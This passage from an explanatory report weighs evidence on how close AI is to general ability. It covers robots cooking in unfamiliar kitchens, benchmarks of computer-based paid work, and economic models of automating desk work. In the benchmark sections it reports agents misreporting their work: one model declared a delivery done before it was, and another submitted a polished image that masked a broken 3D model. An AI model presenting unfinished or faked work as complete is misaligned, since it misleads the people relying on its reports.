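| π0.7, April 2026 | Tasks missing from its training, or new to that type of robot | The task, the robot or both | A range of short and long tasks | Success mostly between 60% and 80% |
| Helix 2.5 (Figure), September 2026 | Tidying a living room, folding towels, making beds | Yes, real homes | 30 homes | 56% of trials completed in full |

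None of the tests in real homes involved cooking. The scores also measure different things, so they don't form a single trend. A robot that puts half the dishes in the sink gets about 50% under π0.5's rules, but would have failed under Figure's, because Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A score of 56% under Figure's rules is therefore a better result than the same score under π0.5's.

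According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, an otherwise comparable model without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour achieved only 9%. The robots received no data from the 30 homes, but they had trained on the same three chores elsewhere. Figure says they recovered from mistakes without direct human help.

Some of π0.7's tasks were also unfamiliar, and several were close to cooking. The robot could scoop rice into a rice cooker and press the plunger on a French press without training on any recordings made specifically for those tasks. It could also slice a whole courgette, peel vegetables and make a peanut butter sandwich, all of which it had trained on. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data.

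The most informative test was cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. When Ai and colleagues simply asked the robot to do this, it failed because the task has several stages and takes up to five minutes. It succeeded when a person gave it instructions one at a time, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The researchers coached it through toasting a bagel in the same way. In both cases the robot could make the individual movements but needed a person to put them in order, which is the part of cooking that language models are good at.

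Ai and colleagues also used the coach's instructions to train a planner, without anyone having to steer the robot's arms to produce more data. The planner directed the robot through five such tasks about as well as the person had. The robot could then do each task alone, but only after a person had walked it through that task, which a guest cooking in a stranger's kitchen would not usually need.

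How new the air fryer was to the model is unclear. S2P Mag's *Une IA robotique apprend désormais seule* reports that the company searched its training data and found two minor examples, one of a robot closing an air fryer and another of a robot putting a plastic bottle in one. Ai and colleagues admit that with so much data, they can't always tell which tasks the model has seen. They think it may be combining parts of familiar skills, and argue that generalising to new tasks mostly consists of doing this. That seems fair for cooking, since few people learn each dish from scratch.

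π0.7 has also matched skilled people at one job with the same arms. Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, to fold shirts by remote control with a large robot that they had never used for folding. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. The software, which had no folding data from that robot either, succeeded 80% of the time. Folding a shirt is a fairly good stand-in for handling soft food, except that nobody has to finish before the shirt burns.

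### Demonstrations, products and remote operators

A video of a robot in a kitchen is weak evidence unless viewers know whether a person is controlling the robot and what it practised beforehand. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* contrasts Google's July 2026 video with a well-known demonstration of Tesla's Optimus robots, in which people operated the robots remotely. Google says that its robots, which screw in a light bulb and tie up a rubbish bag, were fully autonomous and that the video runs at real speed. But Google had trained the model specifically for every task in the video, so the video shows that the robots can do those tasks but gives very little evidence of how they would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

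The hands in that video are much better than the simple grippers on Physical Intelligence's robots. ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) reports that the model can control a five-fingered hand with 22 independent movements well enough to seal a zip-lock bag, though Google says its speed and precision still need work. *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) also concludes that dexterity lags behind the model's other abilities. Google announced a successor on 10 November. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the new model the company's most capable of this type and claims improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety.

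Robots already do useful work in factories, where they can repeat one job in one place. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes a ten-month trial at a BMW plant in which an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. The plant added safety barriers and improved its wireless network for the trial. Households are unlikely to make such changes, and *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that homes also require robots to understand ordinary speech and handle a huge variety of unfamiliar objects.

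The company 1X is already taking orders for its NEO home humanoid, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and says US deliveries will begin in 2026. According to Market Business News, NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely for tasks the robot hasn't learned. If a NEO cooks a meal, the people eating it won't know whether the software or a remote human did the cooking.

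The way Physical Intelligence sells its models suggests that they aren't ready to work in every kitchen without preparation. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), the company invites businesses to upload their own data and adapt its latest models to each use. It says this takes less data than before. A restaurant chain with identical kitchens could find that worthwhile, but a system that needs new recordings for every kitchen hasn't passed Marcus's test.

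### When a general-purpose model runs the errand

If the robots lack planning ability, a large general-purpose model might supply it. In October 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems on practical work, tried a simple version of this in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). The company put general-purpose models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and no arms. The robot's job was to deliver butter to someone in an office.

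The models could look at photos and a map, choose a place for the robot to drive to, and send messages to people. They never had to control a motor directly. Each model tried each task five times. Three people then controlled the same robot with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drive to the entrance and find the packages | 100% | 100% |
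| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the person has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the person confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route as a series of short drives | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |

No single model achieved all the scores in the middle column. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, averaging 40%, compared with 95% for people. With five attempts per task, a score of 40% on a task means two successes, so small differences between models mean little. Sharrock and colleagues think the top score on the route task, 60%, was mostly luck, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls until the robot happened to drift round a corner.

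The gap between models and people is too large to be due to chance. No model ever noticed that the person had left. In another task, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and went back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag held the butter, turned the robot to get a better view, and gave up with the words "I'm lost!" In a kitchen, a robot that made similar mistakes might pour eggs where a pan used to be. The robot's lack of arms can't explain these failures, because none of the tasks needed arms.

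These results are a year old, and the models have since improved a great deal at other tasks. The results are also somewhat unfair to systems trained for robots, although the only one tested, a version of Gemini for robotics, scored just 27%, less than ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Galanti and colleagues reported a much better result in July 2026, using a robot arm at a table. Their program, Pigey, uses a general-purpose model to direct two existing movement systems, one of which is π0.5. The model uses a picture of the table to choose a short task, such as "put the red cup on the plate", and one of the movement systems carries it out. The model then checks a new picture, and a sensor in the gripper detects whether it is holding anything. If the grasp failed, the model tries again or switches to the other movement system.

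In one trial, the instruction was to put a doll in a basket, but no doll was in sight. The model inferred that the doll might be under a box, had the arm move the box, found the doll and put it in the basket. Nobody had trained the movement systems further. Over 30 tasks with a real robot, Galanti and colleagues found that success on the tasks limited mainly by reasoning rose from near zero, when π0.5 received the whole instruction directly, to more than 90%. The program worked with seven different general-purpose models, so the improvement didn't depend on a single unusually good model. In a separate simulated test, success rose from 12.8% to 53.3%.

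Pigey doesn't refute Butter-Bench, because the two set-ups give models different information about failures. Pigey's sensor detects a failed grasp, and its software returns reasons for other failures, such as an object being out of reach. In the butter test, the models had to notice for themselves that a person wasn't there. General-purpose models may therefore be good at deciding what to do about a problem once they have been told of it, but worse at noticing one. A cook has to notice problems that no gripper sensor would detect, such as butter browning while her back is turned. Newer models may also simply be better at both noticing problems and deciding what to do about them.

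The results also bear on whether planning or movement limits the robot more. Sharrock and colleagues wrote that demonstrations such as unloading a dishwasher depended mainly on movement, so companies could use small models for planning. Galanti and colleagues argue that motion alone rarely makes a task hard. Both groups could be right about their own tasks. Pigey made no difference to pick-and-place jobs that were already easy, and better planning would not stop a gripper from tearing an omelette. A robot cook needs both planning and movement to work, often within the same few seconds.

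### How far is this from a competent cook?

Marcus's challenge requires a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. The best systems of 2026 can do several of the necessary tasks, and some can work in homes they have never seen, but they still need coaching or special training to combine the tasks into even a very simple dish. Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer is also easier than making an omelette, because nothing slips or sticks, the machine controls the heat, and an extra minute makes little difference.

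Reliability is the other large gap. Suppose an omelette takes 12 steps and a robot gets each one right 90% of the time. If a single failure ruins the meal, the robot finishes only 28% of its omelettes. If it notices each failure and can try that step once more with the same chance of success, it finishes about 89%. This is why Pigey's checking and retrying matter so much. But some mistakes don't allow a clean second try. If the robot drops an egg on the floor, it has to fetch another and wipe up the first.

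A convincing test would not be hard to design. Someone with no stake in the robot would choose 30 ordinary homes that its developers had never visited, and on the day pick a dish from a list that most home cooks could manage. The robot would use whatever was in the kitchen, without coaching or remote control, and the household would eat the meal. A few people who cook regularly should do the same task in those kitchens for comparison, because even good cooks burn things in unfamiliar pans. If the robot served 27 acceptable meals out of 30, its true success rate would probably lie between about 73% and 98%, which would be strong evidence of competence. A dangerous mistake, such as leaving the gas on, should count against the robot much more than a badly cooked dish, even if it happened only once.

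Marcus also wanted one system to do at least three of his five tasks. A general-purpose model that directs a pair of arms has an advantage there over a vision-language-action model trained only for kitchen work, because it could discuss the film and the novel as well as cook.

His deadline is 2029. In company tests, robots went from tidying in three unfamiliar homes in April 2025 to finishing more than half of three different chores in 30 such homes by September 2026. Robots have also beaten one expert's forecast for household tasks by years. Cooking a simple meal in most kitchens by 2029 therefore seems possible, but no one can predict it with confidence because the tests so far leave out too much of what makes cooking hard, especially hot pans and food that changes while the robot is deciding what to do.

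## Do high scores on cognitive tests carry over to paid work that needs no body?

High scores carry over only in part. By the autumn of 2026, the best general-purpose models were scoring close to the maximum on some of the hardest tests of mathematics and puzzle-solving. But on a set of 240 freelance projects, the best model met a professional's standard in only about one in six. A freelancer can do all of those projects at a desk, so the lack of a body can't explain the failures.

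Computer work is a cleaner test of cognition than cooking. When a robot ruins an omelette, its gripper may be to blame. An AI agent, which is a model that takes many actions in a row towards a goal, has the same screen, keyboard and mouse as a human worker, so if it submits an expense claim for the wrong amount, the equipment is unlikely to be the cause.

The test is imperfect, though. Many agents see the screen as a series of still pictures, so a pop-up that moves between two pictures can make an agent fail even when it knows exactly what to click. Safety rules can also lower scores. Vellum, a software company, notes that on one test of computer use, Anthropic's models scored zero wherever their safeguards were triggered. Evaluators therefore have to look at how an agent failed as well as how often.

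### Puzzles, mathematics and exam questions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to experiment, work out the goal and then reach it. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another.

The two results come from tests that differed mainly in what the model could remember. Each test used a harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's models alike, and the model loses its reasoning after each move, except for any notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

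OpenAI had complained about this before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol, the generation before Astra, solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. With the adapter, Astra reached 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning effort, 34 points above its best Standard score.

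Comparisons between different companies' models should use the 62.7%, because only the Standard harness is the same for all of them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. It is less clear which score to compare with people's. The people ARC Prize tested could remember their earlier reasoning, which supports using the adapter score. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, where the model has to judge what is worth remembering. That judgement also matters at work, since nobody can remember every detail of a long project.

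Astra also needed less practice than people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Yann LeCun's complaint about how slowly AI learns to drive therefore doesn't extend to every kind of task. However, the count leaves out how much the model thinks between moves, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On a plain reading, that includes cooking, which is very different from anything in these games.

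FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra scored 97.6% in September on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish strong models from one another.

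AI systems still have some room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of specialist questions from many academic subjects. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, answered 60.9% correctly without tools and 65.0% with them, according to Anthropic figures reported by Vellum.

In both of these tests, someone else has already found a question worth asking and made sure it has a definite answer. The question doesn't change halfway through, and no client judges how the answer looks.

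### Work that a client would accept

Of the tests that use real work, OpenAI's GDPval is the most like an exam. Experienced people in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied the files needed. Other professionals then compared the model's work with an expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, from September 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as the expert's or better in a little under half of the tasks.

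The Remote Labor Index consists of complete projects from the freelance market. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects in 23 kinds of work, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional labour. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, gives a median of about 11.5 hours and $200 per project. One brief was to recreate an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, as a 3D model and photorealistic pictures.

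Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with that of a paid professional. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose in under a year from 2.5% (6 projects) at launch to 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5.

Some of that rise may be due to better test conditions. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of the usual $50, because it costs more to run.

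Human parity on this test lies somewhere between 50% and 100%, because if two equally good designers took on the same brief, each one's work would match or beat the other's at least half the time. A score of 15.8% is still well short of that.

The failures are often easy to see once someone opens the files. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but it had crude prongs. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and misshapen.

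An automated judge can miss such things. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its average matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while human evaluators passed it on 6.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. To catch the faked bathroom, the judge would have had to open the 3D project in the right program and inspect the geometry, and operating such programs is one of current agents' weakest skills.

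*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three such benchmarks, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but warn that even a very high score wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An architect, for example, also has to find out what the client wants and revise the plan after the client changes her mind.

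### Nearly finished work

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, includes some of those complications. It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads a guide to the claims system, finds the right amount among messy receipts, checks bank records and looks up employee details in an old report. While it works, an email arrives that changes the claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about before submitting anything.

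The tasks average about 27 checkpoints, and software does most of the grading. According to Epoch AI, a task counts as complete only if the agent satisfies every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each one. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The same model scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes.

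Scores have risen quickly since then. In November, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, with 44.3% of tasks completed and a partial score of 77.7%. The leaderboard also listed a second result for the same model at the same effort setting, with 31.4% completed and a partial score of 68.3%. Steel.dev, which tracks such results, attributes the lower result to a run by Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark. Steel.dev also warns that tasks and grading differ between releases of the test, which makes small differences between entries hard to interpret.

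Headline scores can overstate how much work a system completes. OpenAI says that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task. Steel.dev lists this as a partial score on a subset of the tasks, so it doesn't mean that Astra finished nearly three-quarters of them. An expense claim with every receipt attached but the wrong total would earn a good partial score, even though an accounts department would reject it.

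*OSWorld 2.0* found that agents failed when they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived mid-task, guessed instead of asking the user, or skipped the final check. They rarely failed because they couldn't click or write code. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. The models tested were released before the summer, and newer ones probably do better.

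Models failed in similar ways on Butter-Bench a few months earlier, when none noticed that the person waiting for the butter had moved. They were directing a robot, so its camera could have been to blame. Equipment is a less likely cause when an agent overlooks a new email in an inbox it has already opened.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability as a length of time. It estimates how long skilled people need for a collection of tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

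P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs to finish the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of 214 minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer, so 16 hours is the limit of the test and not necessarily of the models.

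A 16-hour horizon means that the model still fails half of the tasks of that length, and an employee who failed half of her two-day assignments would soon lose her job. The 16-hour figure also applies only to the kinds of task METR uses. The median project in the Remote Labor Index takes 11.5 hours, yet Fable 5, a later model from the same company, met the professional standard in only 15.8% of projects.

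The Center for AI Safety tried to apply the time-horizon method to its freelance results and found that it didn't fit, because the models' success rate did not fall as projects got longer. The models failed at some work that is quick for a trained person, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours.

Task length did matter in *OSWorld 2.0*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Both findings can be right, because a long freelance job may consist of hours of drawing, which a machine does quickly, whereas a long office task usually requires keeping track of more facts.

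### Research with no set answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that no program could grade. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents could use the web, but the original findings weren't on it. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented processors. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

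They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but the engineering was good. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and handled every technical problem themselves, including repeated crashes on rented machines, except for one software bug that people had to fix. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

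The agents' judgement was much worse. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept the same basic design, although their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them unread.

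Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all of the same failures. They have not yet reported results for newer models. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and its sister model still describes the model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

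These rejections don't show that the agents fall short of an ordinary person, because most adults couldn't write a NeurIPS paper either. The smaller mistakes are better evidence, since employers expect any office worker to keep to a page limit and to notice that there is plenty of time and money left to fix a report that everyone has criticised.

### Why the scores diverge

Comparisons between tests often involve different models, so it is hard to tell whether the test or the model explains a difference in scores. The table avoids this by listing only results for Astra. The last three come from Snorkel AI's pages, and Astra was the top-scoring model on each of those tests.

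| Test | What it involves | Astra's score |
|---|---|---:|
| ARC-AGI-3, with the adapter | Unfamiliar puzzle games | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics problems with definite answers | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, subset | Office and everyday computer tasks, with partial credit | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work based on researchers' own projects | 68.1% |
| Agentic Coding 2.0 | Complex engineering tasks | 47.6% |
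| MBABench 2.0 | Building financial models in spreadsheets | 15.8% |

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a person who could solve nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 would almost certainly learn to build a decent financial spreadsheet within a few weeks. That pattern comes from studying people, and a model's abilities don't have to go together in the same way. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile.

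Part of the explanation is that exam questions contain everything the model needs. In an office, the necessary fact may be in an old report that nobody mentioned, and the agent has to look there unprompted. Automatic grading also helps models on some tests more than others. If a program can check an answer, developers can train a model on the same kind of problem a huge number of times and reinforce whatever works. They can't do this nearly as easily for a bathroom design, since even a purpose-built judge accepted too much bad work.

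The number of steps matters as well, as it did for the robot's omelette. Suppose a job has 20 independent steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Its chance of getting the whole job right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

An agent that gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would average 95% on partial credit but finish only about 36% of its jobs without a mistake. To finish 95% of them without a mistake, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. A short test with one question per task does not measure how errors accumulate over a long job.

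Real mistakes aren't independent, however. If Claude Opus 5 had a separate 77.7% chance of satisfying each of 27 checkpoints, it would complete about one OSWorld 2.0 task in a thousand. According to Snorkel AI's leaderboard, it completed 44% and earned about 60% of the credit, on average, on the rest. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks. An agent that misunderstands an expense claim at the start will get many later details wrong for the same reason. This suggests that particular difficulties, such as hidden information or a change of plan, cause more failures than random slips do.

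Scores on work tasks are rising too. The best rate on the Remote Labor Index grew about sixfold in less than a year, and the best completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 roughly doubled in five months. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI output on over 6,000 job tasks that a language model could attempt in text. It found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. Because the study covered only text tasks, this finding may not hold for 3D design or music.

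### A remote job as the test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed a test that would include much of what the others leave out. A judge in his "Turing-AGI Test" designs a work assignment that lasts several days and gives it to either a machine or a skilled professional. Both have a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. The assignment might be to train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

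Neither the machine nor the person knows the assignment in advance. Ng argues that developers tune their models to any published set of questions, at least indirectly, and that a fixed set tests only a small part of intelligence. A judge who can invent a new job can also look for a system's weak points, as in Alan Turing's original test, where the judge could ask anything. But Turing's test rewarded systems for fooling people, and Ng notes that imitating human typing errors helped, whereas handling a customer's call properly is harder to fake.

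The training period is the most useful part of Ng's proposed test because a judge could see on the third day whether the machine was still making mistakes that someone had explained on the first day. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index assess finished work, so neither shows whether a system improves after a supervisor corrects it.

Ng doesn't say how many jobs a machine has to do. One is too few, because a specialised call centre system could pass. A judge could require a single system to do several unrelated jobs, as in Marcus's bet. The judge would also need to compare it with several people in each job, because skilled operators differ a good deal.

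The test is in effect the desk-based part of Nils Nilsson's employment test, which also includes jobs such as driving lorries and cooking in restaurants. This fits Ng's definition of AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Ng also wants to reduce hype. He thinks inflated claims are misleading students about what to study and executives about what to invest in, and he writes that if every system failed the test, "that will be a good thing!"

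## How much could the economy change if AI did all desk work but no physical work?

Output might rise by only 10%, or it might grow more than tenfold, depending mostly on how far extra desk work can make up for a shortage of physical work. Nobody has measured this well. While physical work stays limited, a gain of between 10% and slightly over 100% is easier to defend than a tenfold one. These estimates all assume a system that matches people at everything they do through a computer, including the long office tasks that AI agents in 2026 often fail to finish.

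### How much work needs no hands?

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. Those jobs pay better than average, so they account for 46% of wages. Dingel and Neiman used survey answers from O*NET, a US government database of nearly 1,000 occupations, to rule out jobs, such as those where most people worked outdoors every day or where the average worker dealt with violent people at least once a week. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, they see 37% as an upper bound.

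Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, a 2025 study by Matthew Barnett, counts tasks instead of jobs. Barnett had GPT-4o judge whether a person could do each task in O*NET remotely, and he checked a small random sample himself. GPT-4o labeled about 34% of the tasks as remote.

The two similar figures measure different things. In Barnett's data, the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, which is hard to reconcile with 37% of jobs being fully remote. He suspects that the pandemic changed what people would accept. In April 2020, for example, a video call counted as seeing the doctor, even if both doctor and patient would have preferred to meet in person. His figures suggest that many desk tasks belong to jobs that also need somebody present, so an AI that did all the desk work would often take over only part of a job.

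Neither share exactly measures how much an AI could do without physical abilities. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) count surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching as part of the physical half of the economy because they require someone to be present, however much thinking they involve.

### A model with two kinds of work

Economists often describe an economy with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of work into an amount of output. A simple one for this question has two inputs:

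Y = [aX^r + (1−a)Z^r]^(1/r), where r = (s−1)/s

Y is output, X is desk work and Z is physical work. All three start at 1, so Y = 2 means output has doubled. The initial share of desk work is a. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If desk work becomes 10% cheaper relative to physical work, firms use about 5% more of it relative to physical work when s is 0.5, and about 20% more when s is 2. The model leaves out capital, such as buildings and machines.

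Suppose a is 0.35, close to both studies' figures, and s is 0.5. Then r is −1, and the formula simplifies to:

Y = 1 / (0.35/X + 0.65/Z)

1. At the start, X and Z are both 1, so Y = 1/(0.35 + 0.65) = 1.
2. AI multiplies desk work by ten. The first term shrinks to 0.035, and output rises to 1.46.
3. Desk work becomes unlimited. The first term vanishes, and output stops at 1/0.65, or 1.54.
4. All the displaced desk workers take physical jobs. The physical workforce grows from 65 people in every 100 to all 100, so Z is 1.54 and output rises to 2.37.

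Most of the gain from AI comes by the second step, since going from ten times the desk work to an unlimited amount adds only another 0.08.

| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Ten times the desk work | Unlimited desk work | Unlimited, and all displaced workers move |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.71 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.54 | 2.37 |
| 1 | 2.24 | No ceiling | No ceiling |
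| 2 | 3.09 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

When s is 1, r is zero and the formula becomes Y = X^0.35 × Z^0.65. Each tenfold increase in desk work then multiplies output by 2.24.

These numbers are illustrative and depend on the assumptions. Since a stands for a share of income, Dingel and Neiman's 46% of wages may be a better starting point than 35%. Using it would raise the ceiling at s = 0.5 from 1.54 to 1.85. The last column is an optimistic case because it assumes that a former accountant lays tiles as well as a tiler. In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, wages first rise and later fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs.

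Even the middle row would be a large change. An economy growing at 2% a year takes about 22 years to reach 1.54 times its original size.

Barnett uses the same kind of formula and gets bigger results. In his pessimistic case, s is 0.5, AI multiplies the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000, and half of the displaced workers move to other jobs. Output then roughly doubles. Without the job moves, output would reach only about 1.5 times its starting level, so nearly half of the gain comes from displaced workers taking up physical work. In his optimistic case, which he considers more likely, s is 10 and output grows more than tenfold.

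### Why output hits a ceiling

The ceiling follows from Baumol's cost disease, an effect the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones grow. A haircut takes a barber about as long as it did two generations ago, but other trades now pay much more than they did then, so haircuts have to cost more to keep him cutting hair. In farming, machines made food cheap, but people didn't want twenty times as much of it, so agriculture is now only 1% to 2% of the US economy.

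Desk work's share of income would shrink as its output grows, as farming's did, if the elasticity of substitution between desk and physical work (s) is below 1. At s = 0.5, a tenfold increase in desk work would cut its share from 35% to about 5%. Nearly all spending would then go to physical work, which would still be scarce, so making desk work even cheaper would save very little.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply Baumol's idea to automation. They think growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, and output grows steadily instead of exploding. Workers do fewer and fewer of the tasks but still receive about two-thirds of all income in the long run, because the tasks left to them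 are essential and stay expensive.

Economists call such tasks weak links. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. Software makes up around 2% of US output, so unlimited software would add about 2% if s were 0.5, and less than 1% at their preferred value of 0.3. If cognitive work accounts for a third of the economy, they report that unlimited cognitive work would add only 18%, though their formula gives 19%.

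Kording and Marinescu point out that producing food also takes both a cook and a recipe, and they know of no recipe that dramatically improves how much people enjoy a meal. A restaurant that perfected its menu and accounts while keeping the same three cooks would waste less, but the cooks would still limit how many more dinners it could serve.

Cognitive tasks can also be weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices (a common mathematical operation) very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. A fully human-level mind would remove weak links of this kind, but a model that excels at research mathematics and struggles to build a financial spreadsheet would leave some in place, so its effect could fall well below the figures in the table.

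Some of the historical evidence for weak links is less solid than it looks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, the private sector would have missed at least 87% of its later productivity growth, even if existing machines had kept improving. But the calculation assumes that s is 0.3 and relies on ChatGPT's record of when firms automated which tasks. When they halve the automation rate derived from that record, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

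Their figures for computers are more persuasive because they don't depend on that record. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from around 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

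### Which value of s is right?

Nobody has a reliable direct estimate of s for desk and physical work, so economists mostly borrow values from other comparisons.

| Comparison | Value of s | How economists use it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour | 0.3 on average in one review of the research, 0.4 to 0.7 in two recent papers | Jones and Tonetti take 0.3. Kording and Marinescu also borrow from this research. |
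| Food and other goods | About 0.5 | Epoch AI's pessimistic case |
| Skilled and unskilled workers | Mostly 1 to 3, perhaps 4 after correcting for unpublished results | Epoch AI's support for a value above 1 |
| Remote and other workers in the US since 2008 | 12.9 | Epoch AI's own estimate |

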